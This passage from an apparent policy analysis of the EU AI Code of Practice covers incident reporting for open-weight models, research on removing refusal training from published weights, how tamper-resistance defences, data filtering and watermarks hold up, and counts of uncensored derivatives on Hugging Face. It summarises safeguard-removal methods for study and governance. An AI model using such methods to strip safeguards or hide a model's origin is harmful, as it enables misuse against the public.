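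This order suits open-weight developers fairly well, because the items due within days are mostly facts about the incident that a developer can get from the victim, the police or the press. The Code sets no deadline in days after the developer learns of the incident for the items that depend most on prompts and outputs.

### An attack on a hospital, day by day

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk. Someone fine-tunes the model to stop refusing requests and uploads the derivative to a public repository under a new name. A criminal group downloads it and uses it to find weaknesses in a hospital's network and write ransomware.

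On day 1, the ransomware locks the hospital's patient records, and the hospital sends ambulances elsewhere. On day 3, a patient dies after a delay in treatment. The developer may read about this in the news but has no reason to connect the attack with its model, so no reporting deadline has started.

On day 20, a security company publishes an analysis of a server the attackers had rented. The company found a copy of the derivative on the server and scripts that gave the derivative instructions. The derivative's download page names the original model. The developer's monitoring staff read the analysis the same day.

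The developer now has strong grounds to suspect that its model was involved. The deadlines run from day 20, so it must submit an initial report on the cyberattack by day 25. A report on the death would be due by day 30 and one on harm to health or property by day 35, but the earlier report can cover these harms too. If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure and the disruption is irreversible, the initial report is due by day 22. The developer may not know by then whether the hospital can recover its records, so it is safer to report by day 22.

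The better reading of Measure 9.3 is that the clock starts on day 20. The developer might prefer to wait until it has compared the derivative's weights with its own and confirmed the match, say on day 24, which would move the deadline for the cyberattack to day 29. The measure partly supports this, because it counts from awareness of the model's involvement. But it also applies when a Signatory suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", and those words would have little effect if the clock started only at confirmation. A developer could also gain time by investigating slowly.

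The next table lists what the developer could report, and what it could add if the attackers had used a model on the developer's own servers and the developer had kept the relevant logs.

| Item in Measure 9.2 | What the open-weight developer can report | What a hosted provider could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Start and end dates | Dates of the attack, from the hospital or the press | When the attackers first and last used the model |
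| 2. Harm and victims | The locked records, the death and the disruption | Other targets named in the prompts |
| 3. Chain of events | The outline in the security company's analysis | Which steps the model helped with, and in what order |
| 4. Model involved | The derivative and the original model | The exact version that answered each request |
| 5. Material on the model's involvement | The analysis and any files the company shares | The account's logs |
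| 6. The developer's response | Requests to remove the derivative and warnings to hosting companies | Closing the account and adding a filter |
| 7. Recommendations to authorities | Warning other hospitals | Tracing the account holder |
| 8. Root cause, including inputs and outputs | Tests on a copy of the derivative | The actual prompts and answers, and the safeguards that failed |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring | Similar derivatives, forum posts and known malware | Similar requests from other accounts, including failed attempts |

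If the developer submitted its initial report on day 22, the first update is due by day 50. By then the developer could have made progress in finding the root cause. It can download the derivative, if the repository still has it, and compare how often the derivative and the original refuse dangerous requests. It can also ask both models to attack a test network. If the derivative helps and the original refuses, the developer can report with some confidence that fine-tuning removed a safeguard.

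These tests show only what the derivative could have done. Without the attackers' prompts and the model's answers, the developer can't tell whether the model found the decisive weakness or only tidied up code the attackers had already written. The scripts on the rented server might contain some prompts. The police might recover more, but they may not be free to share them. Unless someone supplies this evidence, the developer will have to state in each update and in the final report that it does not know the inputs and outputs. Measure 9.2 allows this because it requires the developer to report only to the best of its knowledge.

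A hosted provider might have noticed the attack while the criminals were preparing it. The open-weight developer in the example first learned of its model's involvement 19 days after the hospital lost its records, and only because the attackers had left behind a server that others could examine. But a hosted provider could also have missed the attack, because attackers can spread their requests over many accounts, use several models or describe each step as harmless maintenance. If it deletes its logs after a month, it may also have lost the evidence by the time anyone asks.

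The original developer may be the only party with a duty under the AI Act to tell the authorities how an AI model was involved in an incident. Whoever made the derivative probably used far too little computing power to become a provider, and so would have no duty to report. Article 73 of the Act contains a separate reporting duty, but the draft guidance by the European Commission (2025) explains that it concerns high-risk AI systems. A criminal group will not file a report about its private attack tool.

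Developers have reason to prepare for such a case because, according to Recital (j), relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time they hear of an incident. An open-weight developer can't save the attackers' prompts, but it can keep digital fingerprints of every version it publishes, copies of widely used derivatives, and contacts at the companies and repositories that distribute them. In the hospital example, a saved copy of the derivative would let the developer run its tests even if the uploader had deleted the original page.

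### Whether the incident is ever resolved

In the glossary, an incident is resolved once the Signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The hospital can restore its records, and the words "if possible" allow for the death, which nobody can undo. Mitigating the risk is harder because saved copies of the derivative still work.

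On a strict reading, the incident stays unresolved for as long as someone could use the derivative to repeat the attack. The developer would then have to update the AI Office every four weeks indefinitely. It would also never have to submit a final report, because the 60-day deadline starts only when the incident is resolved. The drafters are unlikely to have intended either result.

The definition is better read as a test of what the developer has done, because it refers to measures the Signatory has *adopted* and does not require the risk to disappear. If the developer gets the derivative removed from the main repositories, gives hospitals and hosting companies information to help them detect similar attacks, and reassesses its model, it can reasonably call the incident resolved. Promising better safeguards in its next model would not be enough by itself, because that would not reduce the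 risk from the model the attackers used. If the developer finished this work on day 90, its final report would be due by day 150.

The model's risk can still be unacceptable after the incident is closed. The reassessment might show that many people could carry out the same attack. Measure 4.2 would then still apply, although a recall could not retrieve the copies of the weights. If the group attacks a second hospital within the reporting period, the developer may add that attack to its existing report but must keep to the first incident's deadlines.

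### When monitoring ends

The glossary defines post-market monitoring as lasting until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". For a hosted model, this is usually the day the developer switches it off, which also ends most use. An open-weight model has no such day because others can keep sharing and running copies, and the definition does not specify who must stop supplying the model for it to count as retired.

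If only the developer's own supply counts, the developer can end its monitoring duty by deleting the download page and closing any service it runs, while thousands of copies remain in use. If supply by others counts too, the duty lasts as long as companies host the model or repositories offer copies, possibly for many years. The narrow reading is easier to apply, and a developer can reasonably expect to know when its duty ends. But it would let the developer stop monitoring while the risk continued, which fits poorly with the Code's rule that Signatories must interpret every measure in light of its purpose. A compromise would be to continue monitoring while the model is widely used and reduce the effort as newer models replace it, since Recital (c) allows scrutiny to vary with the risk.

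Commitment 9 has no such end point, which makes the dispute less important. It covers the entire model lifecycle, which the Commission takes to include the model's use. A developer that has withdrawn its model would still have to report any incident it learned about and consider the methods in Measure 3.5 for finding incidents. Withdrawal would at most free it from the wider task of tracking the model's capabilities and effects.

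### How the duties changed between drafts

The second draft of the Code appeared on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Between the second draft and the final text, the drafters removed the monitoring duties that open-weight developers would have found hardest to meet, along with several phrases that acknowledged those developers' difficulties.

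The hardest duty in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was to use and enforce licence agreements that obliged companies and users to share key evidence about systemic risks. It applied to Signatories that could not get enough information in other ways. A proposed performance indicator set a target of 50% of licensees reporting useful evidence on the highest risk tiers. If everyone who downloads a model counts as a licensee, a model with 100,000 downloaders would have needed reports from 50,000 of them. A developer that only published its weights would also have had to enforce terms requiring licensees to evaluate the model inside their own systems with the same rigour as the developer, although the draft made some allowance for licensees' resources.

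The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced the performance indicators and compulsory licence terms with a request for best efforts to cooperate with licensees, downstream companies and users. Measure 3.5 of the final text omits that request, leaving only the general encouragement in Recital (e).

The third draft was the most reassuring for open-weight developers on logging. It listed logging as an option only "where technically, legally, and commercially feasible", considering how the developer released the model. The drafters explained that Signatories were not generally required to use specific techniques such as logging or licensing, and could choose methods suited to their business model. The final measure omits the feasibility condition and doesn't mention the release strategy. The practical result is probably the same, since Signatories still only have to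 take the methods into account, and the explanation in the third draft is good evidence of what the drafters meant. But an open-weight developer now has to rely on the word "appropriate" instead of an express condition.

The final text requires monitoring for every systemic risk that the Signatory identifies, whereas previously it was compulsory only at the highest risk tier. The third draft also required all Signatories to collect information about breaches of their use restrictions, which is difficult when most users are unknown. The final text is more flexible and includes this only as one of the eleven examples.

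The rules on outside evaluators became less favourable to open release. In the second draft, developers could give evaluators access by releasing a model under a free and open-source licence, and those whose models were open-weight but not open-source had to facilitate research on them. In the third draft, "fully open-sourcing" a model was an alternative way to fulfil the whole measure on assessment after release, including the part about versions without certain mitigations. Under the final text, any public download of the weights counts as access, whatever the licence, but only to the published version. A developer with an unpublished helpful-only version could have met the third draft's measure by making the released model fully open-source, but under the final text it must also give evaluators access to the unpublished version.

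Incident reporting rules became stricter for all Signatories after the second draft. That draft required reports without undue delay but set no deadlines in days, and Signatories had to keep their records for only 12 months. They were also to concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to infrastructure, and could reuse a report they had already made under another law. The final text of Commitment 9 sets deadlines in days, requires Signatories to keep records for five years, and omits the other two provisions.

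For an open-weight developer, the most important change may be to the root-cause analysis. Both drafts required a description of the model's inputs and outputs only "as far as possible", and the third draft required the chain of events only as far as the Signatory could reconstruct it. The final text drops both qualifications. A developer that cannot obtain the attackers' prompts must rely on the general phrase "to the best of their knowledge", which covers all nine items and was already in the third draft.

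## Experiments on whether safeguards survive in published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights may learn of misuse only after it has caused harm, so it depends heavily on the safeguards it builds in before publication. Under Measure 5.1, these safeguards should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. Researchers can test this by attacking a model in ways open to anyone who holds the weights and comparing what it can do before and after. They usually report the size of a fine-tuning attack in tokens of text or in steps, where each step updates the weights once using a small batch of examples.

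Publishing tests that contain real weapons instructions would be dangerous, so most researchers use stand-ins. A common one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but a model that can answer them is more likely to have knowledge that would help with a weapon or an attack.

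### Removing refusal training

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal training from Meta's Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion). They either fine-tuned a model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or edited its weights directly, without training.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous questions about biological weapons, while the versions stripped of safeguards complied with up to 95%. Refusal training had left the knowledge in place, since accuracy on the biology part of WMDP was nearly the same with or without safeguards, ranging from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

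Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how much dangerous help a model would give by multiplying its accuracy by its rate of compliance. They call the difference in score between the original model and a version stripped of its safeguards the "safety gap", and it grows with model size. Suppose the original models comply 5% of the time and the stripped ones 90%. Removing the safeguards would then raise the score from 0.03 to 0.50 at the smallest model's accuracy, and from 0.04 to 0.77 at the largest model's. A developer that tested only the version it planned to release would see scores of 0.03 and 0.04 and might conclude that the larger model was about as safe as the smaller one.

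The score is rough because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy, and answering a harmless quiz is much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. None of the models had safeguards designed to resist tampering. Still, the attacks needed few resources. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to ordinary questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but editing the weights left it almost unchanged.

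### Defences added after training

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove. One of the best known is TAR, which simulates tampering during an extra stage of training so that the model learns to resist it. Tamirisa and colleagues presented it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) as the first method to withstand the attacks they tried.

Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Dombrowski and colleagues' summary, small changes to the settings of a fine-tuning attack could remove the safeguards. TAR also made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. The original tests had overstated the defences' durability because they covered too few of the attacks a determined person might try.

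Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but independent teams usually undo the same defences within several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used simpler, well-known methods that need no fine-tuning to raise attack success rates against defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

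Shared tests would make it easier to check claims that a safeguard survives fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) combines a range of attacks with standard measures of harmfulness and general ability, so researchers can test different defences in the same way. Until developers use something like it, a developer's own finding that its safeguard survived is weak evidence for a Model Report, particularly if nobody outside the company tried to break it.

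### Filtering the training data

Data filtering has held up better than these later defences. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data for the others.

Their full filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further review. A small language model then screens the rest and selects which to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. The researchers also tried skipping the second stage and removing every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training set. This removed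 many harmless documents, but the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected only by safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores in dangerous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Filtering therefore also protects against accidental weakening of safeguards by users.

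The attack was still small, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs) and using less than 0.1% as much text as the original training. An attacker could train on about 600 times as much before reaching the one-third threshold at which the Commission treats a modifier as a provider. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle may be finding good training material, since creating WMDP and its datasets cost more than $200,000 and truly dangerous material would be harder to obtain. But nobody has established how much material an attacker would need.

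Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions and put a scientific abstract containing the answer in each prompt, and the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. However, no combination withstood both fine-tuning and prompts that contained the answer.

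How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model. But experts find and use technical papers better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would help an attacker less than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models.

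The experiment has other limits. The models were small, not competitive with others of their size, and not trained as chat assistants. The tests used multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins. The results also may not apply to behaviour that requires little specialist knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

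### Suppressing or separating knowledge during training

Several research teams have since tried to improve on filtering by intervening during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data but set some of them aside. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they ran one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents.

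They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens of text this took.

| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual medical words and phrases | 0.16 | 0.23 |
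| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over ordinary filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. If that trend continued, DETER could be very useful for frontier models, but Glarou and Jaggi tested only four sizes, all tiny by current standards. Every method also failed within the attack budget, and the 2.09 million tokens that defeated DETER were only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

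These figures seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering withstood about 300 million tokens. Much of the difference probably comes from how each paper measured success. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, and a model can get better at that by picking up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on specific facts, which take longer to learn. The number of tokens a safeguard can withstand therefore means little unless the developer also says what the attacker was trying to recover.

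A different approach lets the model learn dangerous material but confines it to parts that the developer can remove before release. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In their method, GRAM, a text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the shared parts of the model only some of the time. Deleting the module removes most of what the model learned from those texts.

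In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM worked about as well as filtering. In a comparison at 800 million parameters, it also withstood fine-tuning much better than unlearning applied after training. GRAM worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With half of the training data unlabelled, the filtered model was as good in the subjects meant to be removed as a normal model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for GRAM. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which describes a related method, suggests this is because once a module starts to specialise, unlabelled texts on its subject mostly update that module too.

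With GRAM, a developer could use one training run to produce both a complete model, which it serves to approved users on its own servers, and a version without the dangerous modules, whose weights it publishes. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they tested only a small attack, of about half a million tokens. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method called REX that would move dangerous knowledge into removable parts of an already pretrained model, so developers might not have to repeat pretraining.

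### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it argued that the model would be acceptably safe even without its safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning attacks before release.

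The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it further in each field.

For biology, they trained gpt-oss to browse the web and to work on specialist problems, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols. They compared it with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged to be below "High" capability in biology. A model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. It exceeded the human expert baseline on long written questions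 about biological threats but fell short of it on correcting protocols. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

The researchers also compared the altered gpt-oss with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3). It was generally the strongest of the four in biology, though often by a small margin. In the SecureBio tests it scored about three to five points more than DeepSeek R1. The researchers had not fine-tuned the other three to maximize their harmful capabilities, so the true lead may have been smaller.

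Extra training made little difference to the model's cybersecurity skills. The researchers used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but any improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. In simulated networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

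OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before release, the company examined whether an attacker could raise the model to High capability and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests.

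The study supported the release because the model lacked the dangerous capabilities, not because its safeguards survived. The evidence that it lacked them is good, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But the margin in biology was thin, because the altered gpt-oss was close to o3 and OpenAI was by then treating another of its hosted models, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The researchers also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. OpenAI set the threshold and ran most of the tests itself.

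### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had also reduced the amount of biology in the training data for gpt-oss, with no obvious effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general abilities but without the same reduction. After they trained o4-mini not to refuse, it did no better than gpt-oss in biology, although they had expected it to.

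The most likely explanation is that OpenAI removed too little. It cut several biology datasets by about half, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. If a fact appears in 40 documents, a model trained on 20 of them will probably still learn it. OpenAI had separately filtered out especially hazardous material, but the comparison with o4-mini tested the effect of the halving, so it provides little evidence on whether the stricter filter worked.

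The teams also used different tests, which may have affected their results. O'Brien and colleagues asked for specific facts, while several of OpenAI's tests involved solving practical laboratory problems. A strong reasoning model might solve some of these problems using general biology, which neither team wanted to remove. Casper and colleagues add that developers rarely publish how much they filtered, and that larger models, which learn more from each document, may need more thorough filtering. *Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering can work in a small model but doesn't show how much a frontier developer would have to remove.

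### Whether "sufficiently robust" is attainable

The Code requires risk tiers for four kinds of risk, and safeguards are much more likely to last for some than for others. The prospects are best for biological and chemical weapons, where an attacker may need specific knowledge that most users don't. The direct evidence is mainly from biology, and even there filtering the training data only makes an attack harder.

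Cyberattacks are harder to deal with because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues separated cybersecurity knowledge from the rest of a model, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers, not whether it could break into a network. The gpt-oss results point to a deeper difficulty. If a model fails at hacking mainly because it is a poor agent, then making it better at ordinary software work will also make it better at hacking, and no filter can prevent that without making the model less useful.

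Harmful manipulation probably has the same problem, because it draws on general skill with language. None of these experiments tested a safeguard against loss of control.

The methods tested so far can't make safeguards "sufficiently robust" for a model that would be dangerous without them. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 34 GPU-hours, which might cost about a hundred dollars to rent. The attacker in OpenAI's study had at least a million dollars. Attacking a larger model would cost more, and good training data might be hard to find, but the gap between that cost and that budget is too wide for a developer to rely on these obstacles when claiming that the risk is acceptable. Casper and colleagues doubt more generally whether developers can build in enough tamper resistance to meaningfully hinder misuse.

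Developers have more options when a possibly dangerous model is hosted than when its weights are published. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

A model just below a danger threshold is a harder case. Filtering may keep it below the threshold, but its developer has to test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning, search tools or both. OpenAI's study came closest to such a test, because the altered model had a browser and specialist training, but the researchers did not put back the documents OpenAI had filtered out. If a developer can't run a convincing test, it can still host the model, publish a weaker version, or delay publication, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

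*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar conclusion. Z.AI wrote this guidance with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. It recommends that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, and allow for more uncertainty in their risk estimates. This is notable because Z.AI publishes weights itself, so the recommendations would also burden its own releases.

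### The argument from marginal risk

Supporters of open release can reply that these experiments should instead measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models. On this view, an attacker who can't get a new model will use an equally capable one that is already available, so blocking the new release would sacrifice its benefits without making anyone safer. OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss rests on this reasoning, and Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter testing for models well below the frontier.

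The argument is sound for a single release if the older model is just as available and just as easy to misuse, a condition that hosted models usually fail. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that test scores may not reflect differences such as how easily people can fine-tune or run each model.

The argument breaks down over a series of releases. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test, and the best open-weight model scores 80. If each new release scores three points more than the last, each developer can truthfully say that it added little, but the seventh release scores 101. Together, the developers have made a dangerous model freely available, and none of them can withdraw it.

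Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Their own release, gpt-oss, did slightly better in biology than earlier open-weight models, and the next developer can use it as the new baseline. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. A developer could also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model of a particular year, so that small increases add up in the assessment.

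Low marginal risk can therefore help justify publishing a model that is well below a danger threshold or no more capable than models people can already download. This argument is much weaker for a model near the threshold, because the next small increase in capability may cross it. Showing that a release adds little risk would not by itself satisfy Measure 4.2.

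## What can be observed once weights have been downloaded

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year in a release it could not have reversed. At the time of their paper, people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

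OpenAI's ability to correct flaws differs more between GPT-4o and gpt-oss than its ability to find out about them. Outsiders discovered the flaw in GPT-4o, and they can test gpt-oss even more thoroughly because they have the weights. If they found a similar flaw in gpt-oss, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it would not know how many users had switched to it. Download counts would not show this, because one company may download the same files every time it starts a new server, while another may download them once and serve a million customers.

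### Derivatives without safeguards

The Code's monitoring methods include watching public repositories. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs used this method to find models whose makers had deliberately removed refusal training. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific producers had published. This gave them 17,727 candidate repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted these and rejected 30% as irrelevant.

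The rest dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. They included 3,471 original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. The remaining 725 repositories held malicious datasets or merges, which combine the weights of several models.

Removing safeguards has become much easier. It required some knowledge of a model's internals until late 2025, when a programmer released Heretic, a tool that removes them with a single command. The number of new original models with safeguards removed then rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

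Deleting an original model does little to remove it from circulation, because other people have published an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original. One of the busiest copiers, with 936 repositories in the count, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. 10a Labs reports that copies of those models persist elsewhere but does not say how many. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, so a developer could learn of many derivatives of its models by following a few accounts.

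These figures are rough. GPT-5 did all the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The researchers counted repositories, so the same weights may have been counted more than once, and they did not search private collections or Chinese platforms such as ModelScope. Two earlier studies they cite found 8,608 and 11,000 uncensored models, so the total depends a good deal on how researchers search and what they count.

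Most of these derivatives probably come from models outside the systemic-risk class. About 41% of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The count is therefore better evidence of how easily people remove safeguards than of how often they remove them from models the Code covers.

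*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a provider can detect and revoke harmful changes made through its hosted fine-tuning service, but can do neither with open weights. The paper is right about revocation but too pessimistic about detection. 10a Labs found thousands of modified models, though only because their makers had published them.

### Use restrictions in re-uploaded models

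The Code also suggests collecting information about breaches of use restrictions. Some licences for open-weight models forbid uses such as surveillance or writing malware. But an observer can't recognise a breach involving a derivative without knowing which restrictions apply to it. Fine-tuning carries over a model's capabilities, but the person who uploads the derivative has to restate the licence text.

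Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They reconstructed about a million links between models and their derivatives from tags, model descriptions and repository names. They identified 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of modification. A program decided whether each licence contained such restrictions. It was right for 95% of the 200 licences that the researchers had also labelled with human help.

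The share of descendants that still displayed restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. Starting from 100%, that rate leaves about 35% after two steps and 12% after four. Xu and colleagues also measured how many descendants had public records clear enough to show which terms applied. This share fell to 38% after one step, rose above 50% at some points over the next three, and dropped to 9% after seven. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because fewer than a fifth of the models there had adequate records.

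Information lost at the first modification probably matters more than how far later modifications can be traced. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models that have been through two or more rounds of modification. So a developer that wants to trace its restrictions will mostly be looking at direct derivatives, and the public record is inadequate for well over half of these.

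Xu and colleagues also simulated two remedies. In one, Hugging Face would automatically apply a parent model's restrictions to its derivatives. This did not move the horizon unless the platform enforced it for at least half of the models with missing licence information, because many of those models have no ancestor with a recognisable licence. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better, moving the horizon from seven steps to about 20 with 75% enforcement.

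The study covers what people can see, not what the law requires. A restriction may still bind someone whose copy of the model came without it, and someone who displays the full licence may still break it. Many developers also have no restrictions to pass on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive open-source licences, while 17.8% have custom licences with rules on acceptable use.

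### Recognising a model whose origin is hidden

An uploader can hide which model a derivative was made from by leaving it out of the description and choosing an unrelated name. The developer of the original model then has to examine the derivative itself.

The simplest fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from every byte of a file. If the hashes of two files match, the files are almost certainly identical. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so this method finds exact copies but misses fine-tuned or compressed ones.

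Before release, a developer can also train its model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt, such as a string of nonsense words. It can then send the prompt to a product that it suspects of using the model, without needing the product's weights. An unrelated model would almost never give the same answer. But further fine-tuning may erase the behaviour, and once the developer reveals the prompt to prove its case, other people can train the behaviour away.

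A weight watermark is a signal hidden in a model's weights. In a simple version, the developer generates a secret random sequence of +1s and −1s, one for each weight. It multiplies the sequence by a very small number, ε, and adds the result to the weights. To test a suspect model, the developer multiplies each weight by the matching +1 or −1 and takes the average. The average is close to ε if the model is marked. Otherwise it is close to zero, because the positive and negative terms almost cancel out.

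Suppose a model has 7 billion weights with a typical size of 0.02, and the watermark changes each weight by ε = 0.0001, only half a percent of the typical size. But chance variation in the average is about 0.02/√(7 × 10^9), or 0.00000024, so the signal, ε, is about 400 times as large as the noise.

Such a mark can survive light fine-tuning, which changes most weights very little. Checking for it requires the suspect model's weights, however, so the check does not work on a model available only through a website. It also fails on a model made by distillation, which has its own weights. Casper and colleagues add that some watermarks withstand individual attacks but not several modifications combined.

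An output watermark marks the text a model generates. Each time the model picks a word, the software slightly favours a secret half of the vocabulary. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from that half. The chance that 140 or more would is below one in ten million. The watermark works when the model runs on the developer's servers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can generate text with software that leaves it out.

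Ancestry inference, which tests whether one model was derived from another, needs no preparation before release. Training normally starts from random weights, so the corresponding weights of two separately trained models are unrelated, even if the models behave alike. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them. The developer therefore measures how similar the matching layers of two models are and compares the result with that for models known to be independent. Researchers have used such comparisons to reconstruct whole family trees of models from weights alone.

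These methods still work poorly on merged models, which have several parents, and on distilled models that have a different architecture from the original. Someone may also alter the weights deliberately to hide the connection. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A developer looking only for its own model's descendants needs one comparison per candidate. But if a test wrongly flagged one unrelated model in 1,000, it would produce about 2,100 false matches among the repositories that Xu and colleagues collected.

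All these techniques require a suspect file, product or text, so none can find a copy on a private disk. In the hospital example, the developer could use them only after investigators had recovered the attackers' server. There is also little sign that developers use them. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance techniques in the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models, although a developer might use one without disclosing it.

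### Signals from platforms, hosts and images

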